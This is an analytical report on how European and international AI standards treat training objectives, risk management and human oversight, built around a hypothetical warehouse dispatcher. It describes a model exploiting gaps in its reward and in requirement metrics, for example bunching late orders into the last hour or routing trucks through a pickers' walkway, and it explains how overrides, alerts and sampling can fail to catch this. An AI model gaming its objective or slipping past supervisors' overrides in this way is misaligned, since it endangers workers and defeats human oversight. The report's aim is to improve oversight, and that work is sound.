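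Few people would see the entry. The provider keeps the technical documentation for the authorities, while the warehouse operator receives instructions for use. Since the provider assesses an Annex III dispatcher itself, the first outsider to read the formula may be an official investigating a complaint. The duty also covers only high-risk systems, so if a dispatcher that ignores individual behaviour used the same faulty reward, the Act would not require anyone to record it.

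### Clause 8.3 of the European quality management standard

A European clause on training objectives could fit well in EN 18286, which covers how a provider designs and develops its systems. The October 2025 draft of the standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), uses "objective" mainly in the management sense. A quality objective is a measurable goal that the provider sets so that its systems consistently meet regulatory requirements.

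The draft also uses "quality" more narrowly than businesses usually do, to mean compliance with the AI Act. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, where quality includes customers' expectations. A late delivery does not in itself breach the Act, so a provider could meet every quality objective under the draft while its dispatcher made 60 orders late each hour.

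Clause 8.3 begins with the purpose, which the provider "shall determine". The provider must then translate the applicable regulatory requirements into explicit features that its developers can use in their work. The resulting "AI system requirements" must be:

- complete
- unambiguous
- able to be verified or validated
- free of conflict with each other
- reviewed for continued appropriateness during the system's life

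The provider must also review and approve the requirements before the system goes on the market. More detailed specifications must then meet those requirements and also be verifiable.

This is much stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, whose corresponding control only requires the organisation to specify and document requirements. An assessor could reject "the dispatcher shall work efficiently" as ambiguous and insist on a requirement that a test can confirm, such as a limit on the number of trucks in one aisle. If the provider had written a requirement about delivery times, clause 8.3 would have required it to be precise, and the later clauses on verification and validation would have led to a test.

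It is less certain whether the provider has to write such a requirement. CEN-CENELEC defines AI system requirements as those "derived from regulatory requirements", so a list can be complete under the draft's definition and still omit everything that matters only to customers. Clause 8.3 is a little wider, because its list of required contents ends with "other requirements essential for design and development". An assessor could reasonably argue from this wording that a dispatcher needs a requirement on deadlines, though a provider who disagreed could cite the definition.

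The rule against conflicting requirements also does not cover the weights in a reward. Fast picking, short journeys and punctual delivery compete for the same trucks and pickers. The developers decided part of this trade-off when they chose a weight of 0.2, and the rest, perhaps without noticing, when they left lateness out of the reward. If the provider sets minimum levels for all three, the requirements need not conflict, and the draft does not oblige the provider to explain how the reward balances them above those levels.

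The training objective appears in the draft only inside a definition. The draft defines a machine learning algorithm as one that determines a model's parameters from data "according to given criteria", wording taken from ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology. The reward is one of those criteria. The draft's example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, usually by minimising the sum of the squared errors. The example mentions the line's slope and starting point but not the quantity being minimised. No later clause refers to the "given criteria", and the draft contains no requirement on a loss or reward.

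The draft also does not cover Annex IV's requirement to record what the system optimises. Its Annex ZA, which matches clauses to the law, links clause 8.3 to the Act's duty to have procedures for design and design control. Annex ZA covers only the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires technical documentation to exist and be up to date. The reference to Annex IV comes in a later sentence of that paragraph. A provider could therefore follow the draft in full and still have to consult the Act to learn of the recording requirement.

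The European texts would be more useful if policy B's hidden harm were collisions instead of late orders. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry for the draft standard prEN 18228, gives the scope as risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes risks to organisations. This scope covers near misses in the aisles but not lost customers. It is unclear whether hazard identification would lead a provider to trace the near misses back to the reward.

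The published EN 18286:2026 differs from the draft at least in its scope, which adds the sentence about providers of high-risk systems and no longer lists "improvement" among the things for which the standard sets requirements. The iTeh Standards catalogue page for the CEN standard shows the new scope above a sample of the old draft. Clause 8.3 may also have changed, but a company has to buy the 2026 edition to find out. The most important wording to check is the definition of AI system requirements. If it covers all requirements for the intended purpose, "complete" would be a much stricter requirement.

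### Is a verifiable purpose enough?

ISO/IEC prefers standards that specify performance instead of design, which supports an argument that they should not regulate rewards. On this view, the reward is part of how a company makes its product. The provider states what its system is for and turns that purpose into complete, verifiable requirements. If the system meets them, it is acceptable however its developers trained it.

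The provider writes the intended purpose and can keep it very general. "Assigning picking and transport tasks in warehouses" is a plausible example, and both policies serve it. The AI Act's definition covers the use and its context and conditions, but does not oblige the provider to rank the results that matter. A defender of the standards can fairly answer that nobody expects the purpose alone to rank them, since clause 8.3 then obliges the provider to write requirements.

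Much then depends on whether those requirements are complete. Nobody can prove that they are, although an assessor may find something missing. The people who write the requirements may also have designed the reward, or at least talk every day to those who did. If they all think of the dispatcher as a tool for fast picking, both documents will leave out lateness, and policy B will pass every test based on the requirements.

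The best reply is that requirements draw on more sources than a formula does. CEN-CENELEC includes information from earlier similar designs, where appropriate, and measures that result from risk management. Customers can also add their own terms in a contract, and delivery times are among the first things a warehouse operator would include. A limit of ten late orders an hour is easy to write and verify, and it would rule out policy B whatever its reward. This reply works well for late orders, but less well for results that few warehouses measure, such as how often the dispatcher sends new pickers to the hardest station.

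A system may also meet its requirements and still be unacceptable. A requirement sets a limit on a chosen measure, and a model trained on a different quantity may exploit whatever that measure misses. If the limit is an average of ten late orders an hour over an eight-hour shift, a policy with none for seven hours and 80 in the last hour meets it exactly, but customers whose orders leave in that last hour would be dissatisfied. With monthly retraining on the same reward, the model may find new gaps even after the provider has closed the earlier ones.

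Defenders of the standards also reasonably argue that regulating the reward would not remove the problem. A model can learn from a well-chosen reward and still behave badly in situations that its training did not cover, so someone still has to test its behaviour. Some systems also have no reward for the job they do. The language-model agent that issues production orders, for example, runs on another company's general-purpose model, and the factory directs it through written instructions. A clause on rewards would apply only to the dispatcher, while requirements on results also cover that agent and programs of hand-written rules.

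This is a strong reason to judge systems by their results, but a much weaker reason to ignore the objective during design. In an hour, a developer and a warehouse manager could compare the terms of the reward with the results they want, before the company pays for training. The comparison can reveal something that is missing from both the reward and the requirements, because people looking at a formula with only two terms may ask what else matters. Testing reveals such an omission only if somebody thinks to measure what was left out.

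Annex IV already requires providers of high-risk systems to document one side of that comparison. A standard could also require them to explain which results within the intended purpose the training objective leaves out, and why. No test can prove that a reward captures everything an operator wants, so this would have to be a process requirement, like most of the clauses around it. An assessor could still check that the explanation exists and covers each result named in the requirements, the contract and the sales brochure. In the dispatcher's case, the software company would have had to write about late orders, and would probably have noticed that the penalty for them was zero.

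## Whether risk management would catch a wrong objective

Risk management is the step most likely to make someone compare the reward with what the warehouse needs, because it requires people to ask in advance what could go wrong. Whether it would catch a wrong objective depends on what counts as a risk, which the international and European standards define differently.

### Two definitions of risk

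ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. These are the objectives of the organisation doing the assessment, and the effect can be good or bad. The draft European standard prEN 18228 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. In the May 2026 sample from iTeh Standards, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to such harm.

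| Event in the warehouse | ISO 31000 | Draft prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders go out late | A risk if the company aims to deliver on time | Not a risk |
| Picking runs above plan | A risk, because the deviation can be positive | Not a risk |
| A falling pallet ruins goods | A risk to the company's costs | A risk only if it could also hurt somebody |
| A truck hits a picker | A risk if the company has safety among its objectives | A risk |
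| Pickers skip breaks to keep up | A risk if the company aims to protect its staff | A risk to health and to fair working conditions |
| Older pickers get the heaviest station | A risk if the company aims to treat staff fairly | A risk, as age discrimination |

Under the European draft, interference with a right does not have to cause any detriment. Sending older pickers to the heaviest station therefore counts as interference even if nobody is injured or notices the pattern.

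Under ISO 31000, whether risk management would catch a wrong objective also depends on which organisation is assessing the risk. Late orders are a risk to the warehouse operator because they threaten its contracts with customers. The software company, which chose the reward, would treat them as a risk only if it expects complaints or lost sales.

The two definitions have caused trouble in practice. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), or ISO/IEC 23894, notes that the difference between them "can often cause confusion". The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported that the Commission was amending its request for standards, partly to clear up difficulties such as the definition of a risk.

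The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, states in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that managing risks to an organisation's objectives is fundamentally different from addressing risks to individuals, and that standards for the Act should focus on individuals. That is a sensible priority for a safety law, but it leaves late orders to be dealt with in the contract between vendor and customer.

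### ISO/IEC 23894: advice for organisations

ISO/IEC 23894 "adopts ISO 31000 entirely" and adds considerations specific to AI, according to Deussen's talk at an ISO/IEC workshop, *Risk management* (2022). Where the committee had nothing to add, the text refers readers to ISO 31000. The European edition, iTeh's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), cannot give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act because, as the JRC points out, documents that contain only guidance do not qualify.

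The process is a loop in which an organisation consults the people concerned, sets the scope and the criteria for judging risks, and then identifies, analyses and evaluates the risks. It treats those it finds unacceptable, monitors the results and keeps records. Identification takes up about three pages, more than any other step.

ISO/IEC says an organisation examining its surroundings should consider how AI, especially AI that keeps learning, can affect its ability "to meet contractual obligations and guarantees". A warehouse operator that has promised same-day dispatch could take this as a reason to ask the vendor how the model treats urgent orders. If it asked before buying the dispatcher, it would have a fair chance of discovering the problem of late orders, because a frank vendor would have to answer that the reward ignores urgency. But by then the vendor has probably finished training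 the model, and the vendor's own assessment, which starts from the vendor's objectives, need not cover urgent orders.

Annex A of ISO/IEC 23894 lists common objectives, and Annex B lists common sources of risk. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, gives the headings of both. The eleven objectives include safety, fairness, privacy, robustness and maintainability, but none of them is that the system does the job its buyer needs. The seven sources of risk are a complex environment, a system that people cannot easily understand or explain, the degree of automation, machine learning, hardware faults, problems during the system's life cycle, and immature technology.

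None of these headings mentions a badly specified goal. A team that already suspected a problem with the reward could record it under machine learning or life cycle issues. However, a checklist is useful mainly for reminding people of what they have forgotten, and none of these headings would remind a developer to check whether the reward is missing a term.

The guidance comes closer to addressing unexpected optimisation when it advises that risk management should be dynamic. ISO/IEC notes there that some AI systems can "adapt and optimize", creating changes "on their own". This advice would help if monthly retraining turned a good policy into a bad one, but it is less useful for policy B, which neglects late orders from its first day.

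The same ISO/IEC subcommittee has named the problem in another document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report for developers of safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces it unchanged in *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Its contents include "Complexity of the environment and vague specifications" and "Non-existence of an a priori specification". The introduction describes how repeated reinforcement can make a model overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions.

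The report also has a section on process failure mode and effects analysis for training, in which engineers ask how each step of a process could fail. Choosing the reward is one step, so the method could expose a term missing from it. But the report contains no requirements, and it addresses safety functions, such as the camera that detects people near a robot, rather than order planning.

ISO/IEC 42001 makes part of this advice mandatory. Under clause 6.1.2, an organisation must have an AI risk assessment process that follows from its AI policy and objectives and gives comparable results when repeated. The process must identify risks that help or hinder those objectives and analyse their likelihood and consequences. If the company's only AI objective is to pick 10% more, policy B passes here too, as it does under clause 6.2. Clause 6.1.4 adds an AI system impact assessment, which covers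 the potential consequences of the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse for individuals, groups and societies. The organisation must take the results into account in its risk assessment, so it can't leave out the pickers just because it has set no objective for their welfare. Both clauses require a process but let the organisation choose the method.

### Article 9 and the draft European standard

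Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must also estimate the risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, take account of findings from monitoring after sale, and adopt suitable measures against these risks. If the dispatcher is high-risk because it assigns work by pick rate, this duty also covers how it routes trucks, since the article applies to the whole system.

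The Act does not prescribe a way to calculate risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds no specific method in any document from the Act's impact assessment to the Commission's 2025 guidelines. Providers can take a method from an existing standard for now. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) links risk analysis under Article 9 to clauses 6.4 and 6.5 of ISO/IEC 23894 and expects prEN 18228 to provide a firmer structure later. A provider that follows the ISO/IEC clauses must still use the Act's definition of risk, or it may assess threats to its own business instead of threats to people.

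CEN submitted prEN 18228 to its members for comment in May 2026. The German enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November, and the iTeh Standards catalogue lists the publication date as 30 March 2027. The free sample contains the table of contents, the introduction and most of the definitions, but the requirements in clauses 4 to 12 are only in the paid version.

The standard's scope narrowed during drafting. The original proposal, on the website of the British standards body BSI, covered risks to health, safety and fundamental rights "with impact for individuals, organisations, market and society". ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) still described the scope similarly in February, but mentioned that a revised version was awaiting approval. The May draft excludes risks faced by organisations and addresses only providers.

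### A shortcut through the walkway

The reward can also cause harm of the kind the European draft covers. It subtracts 0.2 for every truck-kilometre, so a route that saves 50 truck-kilometres an hour adds 10 to the reward, as much as picking ten extra lines. Suppose the shortest route runs along a walkway that pickers use. The formula subtracts nothing for encountering pedestrians, so training favours the walkway. Someone following the draft's steps would have several chances to notice this.

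**Intended purpose and misuse.** The analysis starts from the intended purpose. If the instructions describe a warehouse where trucks and people share the floor, the analysis should include collisions from the beginning. It then covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a supervisor might use the dispatcher's completion times to decide whom to dismiss. The shortcut is not misuse, since everybody is using the dispatcher as its maker intended.

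**Characteristics related to risks.** *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) infers from Article 9 that the characteristics a provider considers must include the system's level of autonomy, including which actions need a person and which the system carries out alone. The reward would fit under the same heading, because it determines which of two feasible routes the dispatcher chooses. A careful provider could therefore include the reward, but the heading does not mention it explicitly.

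The draft separates a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from a hazardous situation, in which people or property are exposed to one. A moving truck is a hazard, pickers and trucks together in the walkway are a hazardous situation, and a crushed foot is the harm. A risk scenario presumably connects them, for instance by describing how the trucks got there. A team can describe all of this without asking why the dispatcher tends to route trucks through the walkway. The notes to the definition of a hazard mention one kind of cause, cyber threats and vulnerabilities, but not design choices such as a reward.

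**Estimation.** The draft defines the probability of harm to include people's exposure to the hazardous situation and their chance of avoiding the harm. Suppose trucks and pickers meet in the walkway 10 times an hour under the old routes, and one meeting in 100,000 injures somebody. In 4,000 working hours a year there would be 40,000 meetings and 0.4 injuries, or one every two and a half years. If the trained model raises the number of meetings to 200 an hour, there would be eight injuries a year. An engineer who measured the old traffic would underestimate the risk by a factor of 20, even if the injury rate per meeting were exactly right. Exposure depends on the objective the model has learned, and can change with each monthly retraining.

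**Evaluation.** The provider then compares the estimate with its own criteria. The draft requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. ("Objective" here means free of personal opinion.) It defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context, based on the current values of society. The contents list shows separate procedures for setting criteria for individual and overall residual risk, and an informative annex on the evidence behind the criteria. Bisconti and Galisai's argument against general thresholds also justifies leaving out numbers here. Even strict criteria would not help with the shortcut if nobody had listed it.

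The hierarchy of controls in Article 9(5) gives a provider the best reason to look at the reward. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. It must then add protective measures for risks it cannot eliminate, and give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training. A warning sign for pickers is therefore not enough if the software company could keep trucks out of the walkway by design.

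But a design fix can leave the reward unchanged. The developers could forbid that route, which would remove the risk in the walkway and satisfy the hierarchy for that entry in the file. The retrained model would still be rewarded for every kilometre saved, and might send trucks past the break room door instead. Penalising each encounter with a pedestrian would discourage both routes without ruling either out. For a serious danger, a careful developer would probably use both the ban and the penalty.

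**Residual risk.** After implementing and verifying its controls, the provider evaluates the risk that remains from each hazard and then the overall residual risk. A step called "Completeness of risk control" comes between these two evaluations. The draft largely follows the order of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, and takes its definition of a risk management file from it. In ISO 14971, the step of the same name checks that the manufacturer has dealt with every hazardous situation it has identified. If the European clause means the same, a provider can satisfy it without having found the shortcut.

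**Information after sale.** The provider must also collect and review information from use and decide whether to act. Near misses in the walkway could lead it to re-examine the reward, provided that pickers report them and the operator passes the reports on. This step is valuable because nobody has to foresee the problem, but it comes only after the trucks have started driving among the pickers.

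### The examples in Annex A

Annex A of the draft gives examples of hazards with related risk scenarios, hazardous situations and harms. It is about five pages long. *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German standards body DIN's contents list for the German-English edition, shows that the annex contains a table linking the four. A company has to buy the draft, which costs at least €173.40 from DIN, to learn whether any row concerns a wrong training objective.

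Annex A appears to be what remains of a more ambitious plan. The original proposal included "check lists for AI risk management", a non-exhaustive catalogue of AI-specific risk sources, harms and countermeasures. The plan was also to compare ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 with Article 9 and write the missing text. Even if Annex A lists a faulty reward as an example, the annex is informative, so a provider can conform without considering it. The entry would still matter after an accident, because the provider could hardly argue that nobody had thought of the danger.

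### Does a general duty to find hazards suffice?

Defenders of the European approach can argue that it already covers wrong objectives. Article 9 applies to every reasonably foreseeable risk to people, whatever its cause. A reward that sends trucks into a walkway creates such a risk, so a provider that overlooks it has failed in its duty, and an extra clause about rewards would add nothing. Article 9(3) supports this reading because it limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. The software company clearly controls a reward formula that its own developers wrote.

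They can add that lists of causes become outdated. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most AI risk management standards were written with narrow systems in mind, before the most capable general-purpose models arrived. A clause on rewards would also miss a language-model agent that issues production orders, which a duty to look for hazards would cover.

This reading of the law is convincing, although "reasonably foreseeable" is open to some dispute. Under the draft, providers should take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, defined as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. Researchers have long known that models exploit gaps in their rewards, so a provider would struggle to call the shortcut unforeseeable. It could more plausibly deny that checking a reward for missing terms is accepted practice among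 vendors of warehouse software, though a sentence in the standard would settle that point.

The more serious objection is that a duty to find every foreseeable hazard does not tell a team how to find hazards it has never met. Teams usually start with past accidents, similar products and published lists. For driverless trucks, these sources would give collisions, falling loads and battery fires. They would not show that this particular model had learned to prefer the walkway, because that preference did not exist before training. An assessor can check that each hazard in the file has an estimate and a control, but cannot tell from the file that a hazard is missing. A court could later hold that the provider should have foreseen the danger, which might compensate the injured picker but would not have prevented the injury.

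How often real teams would miss such a hazard is an open question, and probably depends on whom they ask. A shift supervisor knows that pickers crowd into the walkway when shifts change, while a developer in another city may have only a floor plan. An earlier text of prEN 18228 suggested, under the definition of verification, that for hazards to fundamental rights a provider could check its identification of risks by consulting people who might be affected and asking independent experts to review the work. CEN-CENELEC reproduced that text in the October 2025 draft on quality management.

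The definition of verification in the May 2026 draft no longer contains that note. The draft defines consultation, but describes it as useful "when defining risk acceptability criteria and when evaluating risks". These steps either come after somebody has found the hazard or do not involve finding one. The requirements may ask for more. The international guidance is clearer on this point, since ISO/IEC recommends dialogue with diverse groups inside and outside the organisation and says they can help identify risks connected with data.

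Consultation works better if the people consulted can see what the model learned to maximise. A supervisor who sees only a list of truck hazards will probably comment on the trucks. If the group can see the formula, it can look for the easiest way to improve each term and check whether the formula counts each harm. The easiest way to reduce truck-kilometres is to take shortcuts, and the supervisor knows where they are. This exercise would fit under the draft's step on characteristics related to risks. It would probably also identify the late orders, although the software company could then leave them out of the risk management file.

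## Human oversight and override in AI standards

If the software company never notices the shortcut through the walkway, the shift supervisor may be the last safeguard against a truck hitting a picker. Article 14 of the AI Act relies on such human oversight to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

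The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. "Intervene" covers several actions that need different software functions, so a system can support some of them and not others.

| Action | Meaning | Dispatcher example | What it leaves undone |
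|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Watch the system and understand its output | The supervisor sees on a map that truck 17 is heading for the walkway | The truck keeps driving |
| Disregard | Decline to act on an output | The dispatcher suggests station 4 for a picker, and the supervisor leaves her at station 2 | The dispatcher may go on planning as if she had moved |
| Override | Replace the output with another decision | The supervisor gives truck 17's pallet to truck 23, which takes another aisle | The dispatcher may choose the walkway again for the next pallet |
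| Reverse | Undo the effects of an output | Truck 17 brings back a pallet it took to the wrong dock | Nobody can recover the lost time, or goods that have left on a lorry |
| Stop | Interrupt the system | The supervisor halts the dispatcher, which issues no new tasks | The trucks carry on with the tasks they have |
| Move to a safe state | Bring the system, and what it controls, to a condition without unacceptable risk | Every truck clears the walkways and fire exits, lowers its load and stands still | Work waits until somebody restarts it |

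Disregarding an output works only when the output is advice. The dispatcher sends its orders straight to the trucks, so truck 17 has already left by the time the supervisor disagrees. An override may not last if the dispatcher recalculates its plan, say, every 30 seconds. Unless the software locks the supervisor's choice, the next plan may give the pallet back to truck 17. A quick demonstration of the cancel command would not reveal this.

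### What Article 14 requires of the system and of people

The first paragraph requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, including through suitable interfaces. The third requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under the fourth, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things:

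- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure

These duties all fall on the provider. The warehouse operator's duties, as deployer, come from Article 26. Article 14 does not oblige the supervisor to watch the screen or cancel a bad assignment. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervision agency also expects the deployer to run acceptance tests before relying on the system (AESIA, 2025). The operator could use these tests to check whether a cancelled assignment stays cancelled.

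The fourth paragraph is a system requirement when judged by what an assessor must examine, because nobody can tell from the files whether a supervisor can override an assignment. It also limits what the provider can leave to its customer, because the customer can't add a missing cancel command.

The requirement is flexible, though, because the words "as appropriate and proportionate" apply to all five abilities. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace proportionality to the Commission's 2020 White Paper. They argue that it leaves little leeway, since the rules apply only to systems that lawmakers already consider high-risk. If they are right, the software company could hardly omit the cancel command. It could still dispute how fast the command must work, or whether the supervisor must be able to cancel 20 assignments at once,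 because Article 14 sets no time limit, ratio of supervisors to decisions or minimum share of decisions to review.

The White Paper listed four forms of oversight: a person approves each output before it takes effect, a person reviews it afterwards, a person watches in real time and can switch the system off, or the designers build in limits on what the system can do. Article 14 does not choose between them. The fourth form appears more clearly in Recital 73. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* explains that this recital calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override and that guarantee it responds to human intervention. A lock on the supervisor's choice would be such a constraint, but a recital cannot require one.

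Two of the five abilities are narrower than they sound. Under the last, the stop procedure must let "the system" come to a halt in a safe state, and "the system" means the AI system. A dispatcher that has stopped issuing tasks has arguably halted, even if its 60 trucks are still driving. Whether the trucks count as part of the system depends on where the provider draws the system's boundary. The duty to stop the trucks themselves comes from machinery law.

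Article 14's requirement on automation bias is narrower still. It requires only that people can remain aware of the bias, although VDE, the German electrical engineering association, summarises it as "Prevention of automation bias" in its overview of the Act. A banner on the screen might meet this requirement even if every supervisor ignored it.

### The draft European standard, by its headings

Human oversight was originally going to share a standard with logging and transparency. AESIA's December 2025 guide still refers to that combined draft, prEN 18229-1. Oversight now has its own part, prEN 18229-3, whose enquiry in Germany ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026, according to DIN. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the new part's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector, primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market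 or put them into service.

The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is free, but the clauses are only in the paid draft. The second column of the table is therefore inferred from the headings, and any of these clauses could be a recommendation rather than a requirement.

| Clause and heading | Probable content, inferred from the heading | Dispatcher example |
|---|---|---|
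| 5.2.1 Identification of risk scenarios | Find the risks that need a person | Trucks and pickers share the walkway |
| 5.2.2 Reaction timeframe | Establish how long a person has to act | Seconds before a truck reaches the walkway |
| 5.2.4 Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | Deal with cases where nobody could act in time | A truck turns into the walkway from the next aisle |
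| 5.2.5 Overload and conflict | Deal with too many demands on one person, or contradictory ones | A blocked aisle sets off 20 alerts |
| 5.3.2 Retrospective review measures | Check decisions after they take effect | A weekly list of who worked at the heaviest station |
| 5.3.3 Alert-triggered intervention measures | Have the system call a person | A warning that a route crosses a walkway |
| 5.3.4 Continuous monitoring measures | Have a person watch throughout | A live map of the trucks |
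| 5.4 Specification of deployer-implemented oversight measures | Set conditions and limits on what the provider leaves to its customer | A guard at the walkway |
| 5.5 Automation bias and human factors | Make people aware of the bias and test for it | Deliberately bad assignments in a training session |
| 5.6 Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools | Help people understand the output, and supply training material | The screen shows why truck 17 got the job |
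| 5.7 Functional requirements for designated person intervention functions | Provide functions to disregard, override, reverse and reach a safe state | A cancel command with a lock |

The reaction timeframe probably determines much of the rest. Suppose truck 17 is travelling at 2 metres per second and is 30 metres from the walkway when the dispatcher chooses the route, so it will arrive in 15 seconds. If the alert takes 2 seconds to appear, and the supervisor takes 5 to look up, 4 to read it and 2 to cancel, the command is sent after 13 seconds. If the truck needs 2 more seconds to receive it and stop, it stops at the edge of the walkway, with no margin for delay if the supervisor is on the phone.

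Other harms develop much more slowly. Pickers who skip breaks to keep up can become exhausted over a shift, which gives a supervisor hours to respond to an alert. A tendency to send older pickers to the heaviest station may become visible only after several weeks, so a retrospective review would suit it better than a live map. The draft's three categories of measure fit these different speeds well, if the provider has identified the harms. If the scenarios in clause 5.2.1 come from the risk management file, a shortcut missing from that file will have no oversight measure.

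The draft's clause on infeasibility could be a strength or a loophole, and its heading does not show which. The draft has to address infeasibility because Article 14 accepts that some measures are not technically feasible to build in. The clause could require the provider to replace the missing human intervention with an automatic limit, such as a speed cap or a closed route, or it could let the provider simply document that nobody could react in time.

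Clause 5.4 could close a gap in Article 14, which lets a provider rely on measures that the deployer carries out. Its subheadings refer to conditions, documentation, "Limitations on residual risk" and notifications. If the limitations cap the risk that a provider may pass on, the software company could not handle the walkway problem just by telling the operator in the manual to post a guard. This may be the most important clause in the draft for a warehouse operator, because it would determine how much of the safety work the operator has to staff and pay for.

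Clause 5.7 gives disregard, override, reverse and "Safe state transition" a subclause each. Stopping has no separate heading, which suggests that the committee treats it as one way of reaching a safe state. That would be better than a bare stop button, since freezing every truck where it stands could block a fire exit. The title also calls these functional requirements. If the clauses use "shall", an assessor would have to try the functions on the dispatcher itself, and override would become a system requirement with more definite content than in Article 14. Clause 5.7 is only about two pages long, roughly the same as the rules for remote biometric identification that follow it, so details such as a lock against replanning may not fit.

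### Controllability and the international guidance

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) has the most precise vocabulary of the international texts on human oversight and override. It treats controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. A system is controllable if it meets two conditions. First, it can represent its states to a controller well enough for the controller to control it. Second, it can accept and execute the controller's instructions, which then change its state. For example, an AI dispatcher with no cancel command fails the second condition even if its map is excellent, and a map that lags by a minute may be enough to fail the first.

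The specification also describes transfers of control. A controller "engages" by taking over control points, the parts of the interface where control is possible, and "disengages" by releasing them. The handover does not itself change what the system does. If the supervisor takes over aisle 12 after a spill, somebody still has to redirect the trucks in that aisle. ISO/IEC warns of uncertainty on either side during a transfer. The supervisor might believe that the dispatcher is still managing the aisle when the dispatcher has already released it, which would leave nobody managing it.

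Its definition of a safe state is stricter than the usual one in safety engineering. The state must neither have nor lead to "unwanted consequences or loss of control", and a note classes uncertain states as unsafe. So if the supervisor's screen freezes and nobody knows what the trucks are doing, the system is in an unsafe state even if every truck is driving correctly. That rule is sensible, but "unwanted consequences" is harder to apply. Bringing a warehouse to a standstill delays orders, which is also unwanted, so a company that uses the definition has to decide which consequences count.

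ISO/IEC defines the controller as an authorised human "or another external agent", so a second program that monitors the dispatcher and closes the walkway would qualify. The specification therefore guarantees human authority less strongly than Article 14 does, but it is more useful for hazards that develop in 15 seconds.

The document is primarily guidance, according to its introduction. Its contents list includes a clause on controllability requirements, part of which covers systems that keep learning, and another clause on testing whether control works. A buyer could cite those clauses in a contract.

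ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 42105, extends the specification to human control and monitoring over the whole life of a system. National bodies began a 12-week ballot on it on 24 November 2025, and DIN took comments until 16 February 2026. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue lists the ballot as the draft's latest stage. Even after publication, it would only be guidance. According to ISO, a newer project on human-machine teaming is to specify requirements for how organisations implement such teams, which would presumably be process requirements.

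ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves the matter to guidance. Under the control on objectives for responsible use, its Annex B advises organisations to decide at which stages they need meaningful human oversight. One of its examples is human reviewers with authority to override the system's decisions. Organisations need only consider this advice, like the rest of the annex, and the example concerns the reviewers' authority, which a manager can grant without changing the system. A warehouse could therefore be certified even if its supervisor has full authority over the dispatcher but no mechanism for overriding it.

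### Twenty thousand decisions a day

Suppose the dispatcher makes 20,000 decisions in a 16-hour day, or one every 2.9 seconds. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, reviewing them all would take 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A warehouse with 40 pickers won't hire 21 reviewers, and doing so would defeat the purpose of the dispatcher. Griesel and Matschak likewise ask how intensive oversight can apply to software that companies buy for the efficiency of autonomous decisions.

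Now suppose that one decision in 1,000 is bad, or 20 a day, and that supervisors can spare about two hours a day for reviews. In that time they could check a random sample of 240 decisions, or 1.2% of the total. Alternatively, the software company could program alerts for suspicious assignments. Suppose the alerts flag 200 decisions a day, including 16 of the 20 bad ones.

| Scheme | Decisions reviewed per day | Time needed | Bad decisions among them |
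|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 20,000 | 167 hours | 20 |
| Random sample | 240 | 2 hours | 0.24 on average |
| Alerts | 200 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 16 |
| Alerts and a sample of 40 others | 240 | 2 hours | Just over 16 |

For the same effort, reviewing alerts covers about 67 times as many bad decisions as reviewing the random sample. The sample has a 21% chance of including at least one bad decision on any day and a 70% chance over five days, so it can show that there is a problem, but it prevents almost none of the harm.

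The alerts have a different weakness. They detect only what somebody programmed them to detect, so if the developers never thought of the walkway, no alert will detect it. Even a small sample helps here, as long as the problem is common. If one assignment in ten sends a truck through the walkway, the chance that 40 random assignments include none is 0.9 to the power of 40, or 1.5%. A supervisor who knows the building would very probably see the pattern on the first day. The sample of 40 is almost useless for the four rare bad decisions that the alerts miss, because it would include one about every four months. Pickers would probably report them sooner.

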